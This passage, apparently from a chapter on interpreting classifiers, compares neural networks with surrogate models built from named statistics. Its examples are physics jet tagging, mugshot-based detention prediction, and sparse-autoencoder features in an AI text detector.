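$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (z_i z_j z_k z_l)^2 \,\big(\theta_{ij}\,\theta_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}\,\theta_{il}\big)^{1/2},$$

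where $z_i$ is the share of the momentum in cell $i$ and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angular distance between cells $i$ and $j$. The product is zero unless three of the cells lie in different directions, so the statistic measures departures from two clean clusters, with most weight on the energetic particles. Adding it raised the AUC to 0.9528, which closed the gap within the uncertainty.

The ADO, however, stayed at 0.971, so the two networks still ordered about 3% of pairs differently, with one network right and the other wrong in each. The AUCs imply that before the seventh statistic was added, only the image network was right in about 1.6% of all pairs, and only the small network was right in about 1.3%. Afterwards, both figures were about 1.4%. The seventh statistic therefore made the small network as accurate as the image network without making their decisions noticeably more similar. Faucett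 and colleagues likewise conclude that the image network uses further information. Some of the 3% may also be chance variation from training, which one could estimate by computing the ADO between two copies of the image network trained from different random starts.

The choice of the seventh statistic was also close to arbitrary. On the disputed pairs, it had an ADO of 0.6207, while the third-ranked candidate, the number of particles in the jet, had 0.6205 and raised the AUC to 0.9525. The physicists suggest that one statistic describes W jets better and the other describes ordinary jets better, but that both affect the decisions similarly. The search does not show which of them, if either, the image network computes.

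A second search started with only the jet's mass and momentum, which gave an AUC of 0.9119. Adding seven polynomials raised the AUC to 0.9528, with an ADO of 0.974. When the true labels rather than the image network guided the search, the AUC never rose above 0.951, because the search kept working on pairs that even the best possible classifier would get wrong.

The search adds one statistic at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together, as well as ratios that aren't on the list. If the search fails, the network may be using something outside the family or a complicated combination of its members. Even a network that received 486 polynomials at once, along with mass and momentum, had an ADO of only 0.978, although its AUC of 0.9535 was slightly higher than the image network's.

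Economists have also looked for new ideas in cases where a network's predictions differ from those of an existing theory. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a study of strategic games that focused on those where a learned model predicted people's choices correctly and the leading economic models did not. The important features in these games suggested that players sort the available actions into two classes.

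### Adding the statistics to the network

Agarwal and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving a network the expert variables alongside the raw data and comparing the relevance scores of the two. If the expert variables capture everything useful in the raw data, the raw data should receive little relevance.

The first test used a million artificial jet images, each with two clusters. The classes differed only in the angle between the clusters and in how the momentum was divided between them. When the network received these two numbers along with the image, they got by far the most relevance. On a scale where the highest-scoring input for each jet is 1, the image got between 0 and 0.1, varying across four training runs.

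A recurrent network, which read the particles as a list, had similar accuracy but gave the opposite result. Most of the relevance went to the particles' individual momentum shares, although the network also received their sum directly. High relevance for the raw data is therefore poor evidence that the expert variables are incomplete, because the network may be getting the same information from the raw data instead.

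On realistic simulations of another particle, the Z boson, they compared several sets of inputs.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.932 |
| Expert variables, without particle types and origins | 0.957 |
| All expert variables | 0.976 |
| Image and all expert variables | 0.984 |

In the combined network, the image had more relevance than any single expert variable. This comparison favours the image, since its score is the sum of absolute values over 256 pixels, but the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation because the artificial images had just as many and scored low. The increase in AUC from 0.976 to 0.984 is better evidence that the image contains something useful that the expert variables miss. But it does not show that the image-only network, which was the least accurate of the four, used it.

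### What known facial features leave out

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, measured the share of a network's predictions that known features didn't explain, then tried to name what else the network was using. The network learned to predict from defendants' mugshots whether judges in North Carolina would have them wait for trial in jail or at home. Its AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender.

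They regressed the network's predictions for 9,604 cases on known features, adding a few at a time, to find out whether the network had learned only what people already knew about faces.

| Features in the regression | Variance of the network's predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Also age and race | 19.9% |
| Also skin tone | 20.4% |
| Also attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness | 22.0% |
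| Also people's guesses about the judge's decision | 22.3% |

Almost 78% remained unexplained. Some of this could be error in the ratings, since volunteers' impressions measure a face's features imperfectly. Some could also be quirks of the network that have nothing to do with judges, which is plausible because its AUC is so low.

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the remainder was only quirks by predicting the judges' actual decisions. The known features, without the guesses, explained 1.6% of the variance in decisions, and adding the network's prediction raised this to 3.7%. Controlling for these features lowered the prediction's coefficient only from 0.70 to 0.63. The network's prediction therefore contains information about the decisions that the known features do not.

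To put that information into words, they used a second network that generates realistic faces. It changed a face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, which produced pairs of similar faces with different predictions. Paid participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many said that one face looked tidier and better groomed.

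The researchers asked participants to name the feature, because the researchers might have read their own ideas into the pictures. The participants named grooming. Other participants then rated real mugshots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers next generated new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a wide, full face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

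Judges released defendants with either feature more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the fullest and the thinnest faces. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The main findings also held in 19,009 cases that the researchers had not used until the journal accepted the paper.

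This is good evidence that the procedure can add informative statistics to a list. The evidence that the network uses grooming is weaker, because the ratings of real mugshots show only that grooming correlates with the network's output, and the generated pairs may differ in ways nobody described. A direct test would change only the grooming and record the network's prediction, using the previous section's checks on generated images. Ludwig and Mullainathan also say that establishing a causal effect on the judges' decisions is beyond the paper's scope. The procedure also can't find a feature that people have no words for.

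### Features from inside a text detector

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) took candidate features from inside the detector instead of from a list of statistics. They trained the language model Gemma-2-2B to detect machine-written text, then rebuilt the detector in four steps from named features.

1. They trained sparse autoencoders, as in the study of stereotypes described earlier, to split the hidden activity in four layers into thousands of features.
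2. Another language model looked at passages that activated a feature to different degrees and wrote a description of at most 20 words.
3. The same model used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other texts. The team kept features for which the predicted and true levels had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.
4. They trained a simple weighted sum of the remaining features to classify texts.

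The table compares this rebuilt detector with the original network and two alternatives. "Detected" is the share of machine texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

| Detector | Familiar texts: AUC | Familiar texts: detected | Unfamiliar texts: AUC | Unfamiliar texts: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.998 | 98.9% | 0.856 | 53.2% |
| Rebuilt from its named features | 0.992 | 96.7% | 0.824 | 49.1% |
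| Named features of Gemma before detector training | 0.969 | 81.4% | 0.953 | 89.2% |
| Over 930 hand-designed statistics | 0.819 | 36.2% | 0.777 | 33.6% |

The named features recovered nearly all of the original's accuracy on familiar texts, while the hand-designed statistics fell far short. (The same kind of weighted sum combined the statistics, and a more flexible classifier did substantially better with them.)

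Some features show why a list drawn up in advance would miss so much. In a version trained on reviews of scientific papers, one feature was active on double colons after bold headings. It occurred in 54,293 machine-written reviews and 11 human ones. Another was active on "seem" or "seems" in statements of opinion, and occurred in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 machine-written ones. A linguist might have thought to count hedges such as "seem", but probably not double colons after bold headings.

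To test the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. They then compared each feature's importance with the change in the rebuilt detector's output after its removal. The rank correlation was 0.80 for reviews and 0.62 for general texts. The output changed in the expected direction for 99% of features in reviews and 73% in general texts. The rewrites also changed other features, though much less than the intended one.

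A description can be accurate on the available texts and still be too broad. The paper describes a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the description will probably be "the word Tom", and it will pass the test perfectly. In an informal check, language models turned some descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched their feature almost perfectly, and the rest matched too much text to varying degrees. For those features, the named statistic only approximates what the network computes.

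### From a matching surrogate to a mechanism

A *surrogate* is a simpler classifier that reproduces the decisions of another. If a surrogate built from seven statistics matches a network, those statistics contain enough information to reproduce the network's decisions on the inputs tested, but the network does not necessarily compute them.

The two searches by Faucett and colleagues produced two surrogates for the same image network, both with an AUC of 0.9528 and with ADOs of 0.971 and 0.974. The surrogates share only one input, the jet mass. They may be two ways of calculating nearly the same thing, but at most one of them can describe the steps that the image network takes.

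A surrogate can also stop matching when the inputs change. Return to the detector that uses sentence length and type-token ratio, and to the surrogate $0.9\,s_2 + 0.3\,s_3$, which uses commas instead of sentence length. The error is $s_1 - 0.9\,s_2$. If sentence length and commas correlate at $\rho$, the unexplained share is

$$U = \frac{1.81 - 1.8\rho}{1.09}.$$

In the original collection, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $U$ is 17%. For the same detector and surrogate in a collection with the same means and variances but a $\rho$ of 0.3, $U$ is 117%, so the surrogate predicts the output worse than a constant would.

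Real classifiers can diverge in this way too. El Attar and colleagues compared a linear classifier based on their 284 linguistic statistics with a neural detector. On familiar kinds of text, the neural detector had the higher AUC (0.985 against 0.969) and macro F1 (0.907 against 0.832). On new kinds of text from new language models, the neural detector's macro F1 fell to 0.703, below the linear classifier's 0.811. The AUCs remained close, at 0.892 and 0.883, so much of the reversal probably comes from where the scores fell relative to the threshold. The linear classifier was not strictly a surrogate, because it had learned from the true labels rather than from the neural detector's outputs. Still, no one could have predicted the reversal from the results on familiar text alone. Similarly, H1 agreed with ImaGene less often once the simulated human history was more realistic.

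The detector rebuilt from sparse-autoencoder features passes a harder test, because it becomes less accurate on the same unfamiliar texts as the original. But its inputs come from the original's hidden activity, so it will repeat some of the original's errors even if its weighted sum doesn't resemble the original's later steps. The comparison also uses overall accuracy, and two detectors can be equally accurate while misclassifying different texts. Computing the ADO between the original and the rebuilt detector would show how often they agree on individual pairs.

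None of this matters much to someone who replaces the network with the surrogate. Faucett and colleagues recommend something close to this for physics. They suggest training a deep network to find out how much accuracy is possible, then looking for a small set of understandable statistics that achieves it. Physicists can check and calibrate each statistic separately, and they know what the new classifier uses because they chose its inputs.

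The most useful inputs for studying the original network are those on which rival surrogates disagree. For the text detector, an analyst could build one surrogate from sentence length and another from commas, then lengthen the sentences in a set of texts without adding commas. The first surrogate predicts that the output will rise by a certain amount, and the second predicts no change.
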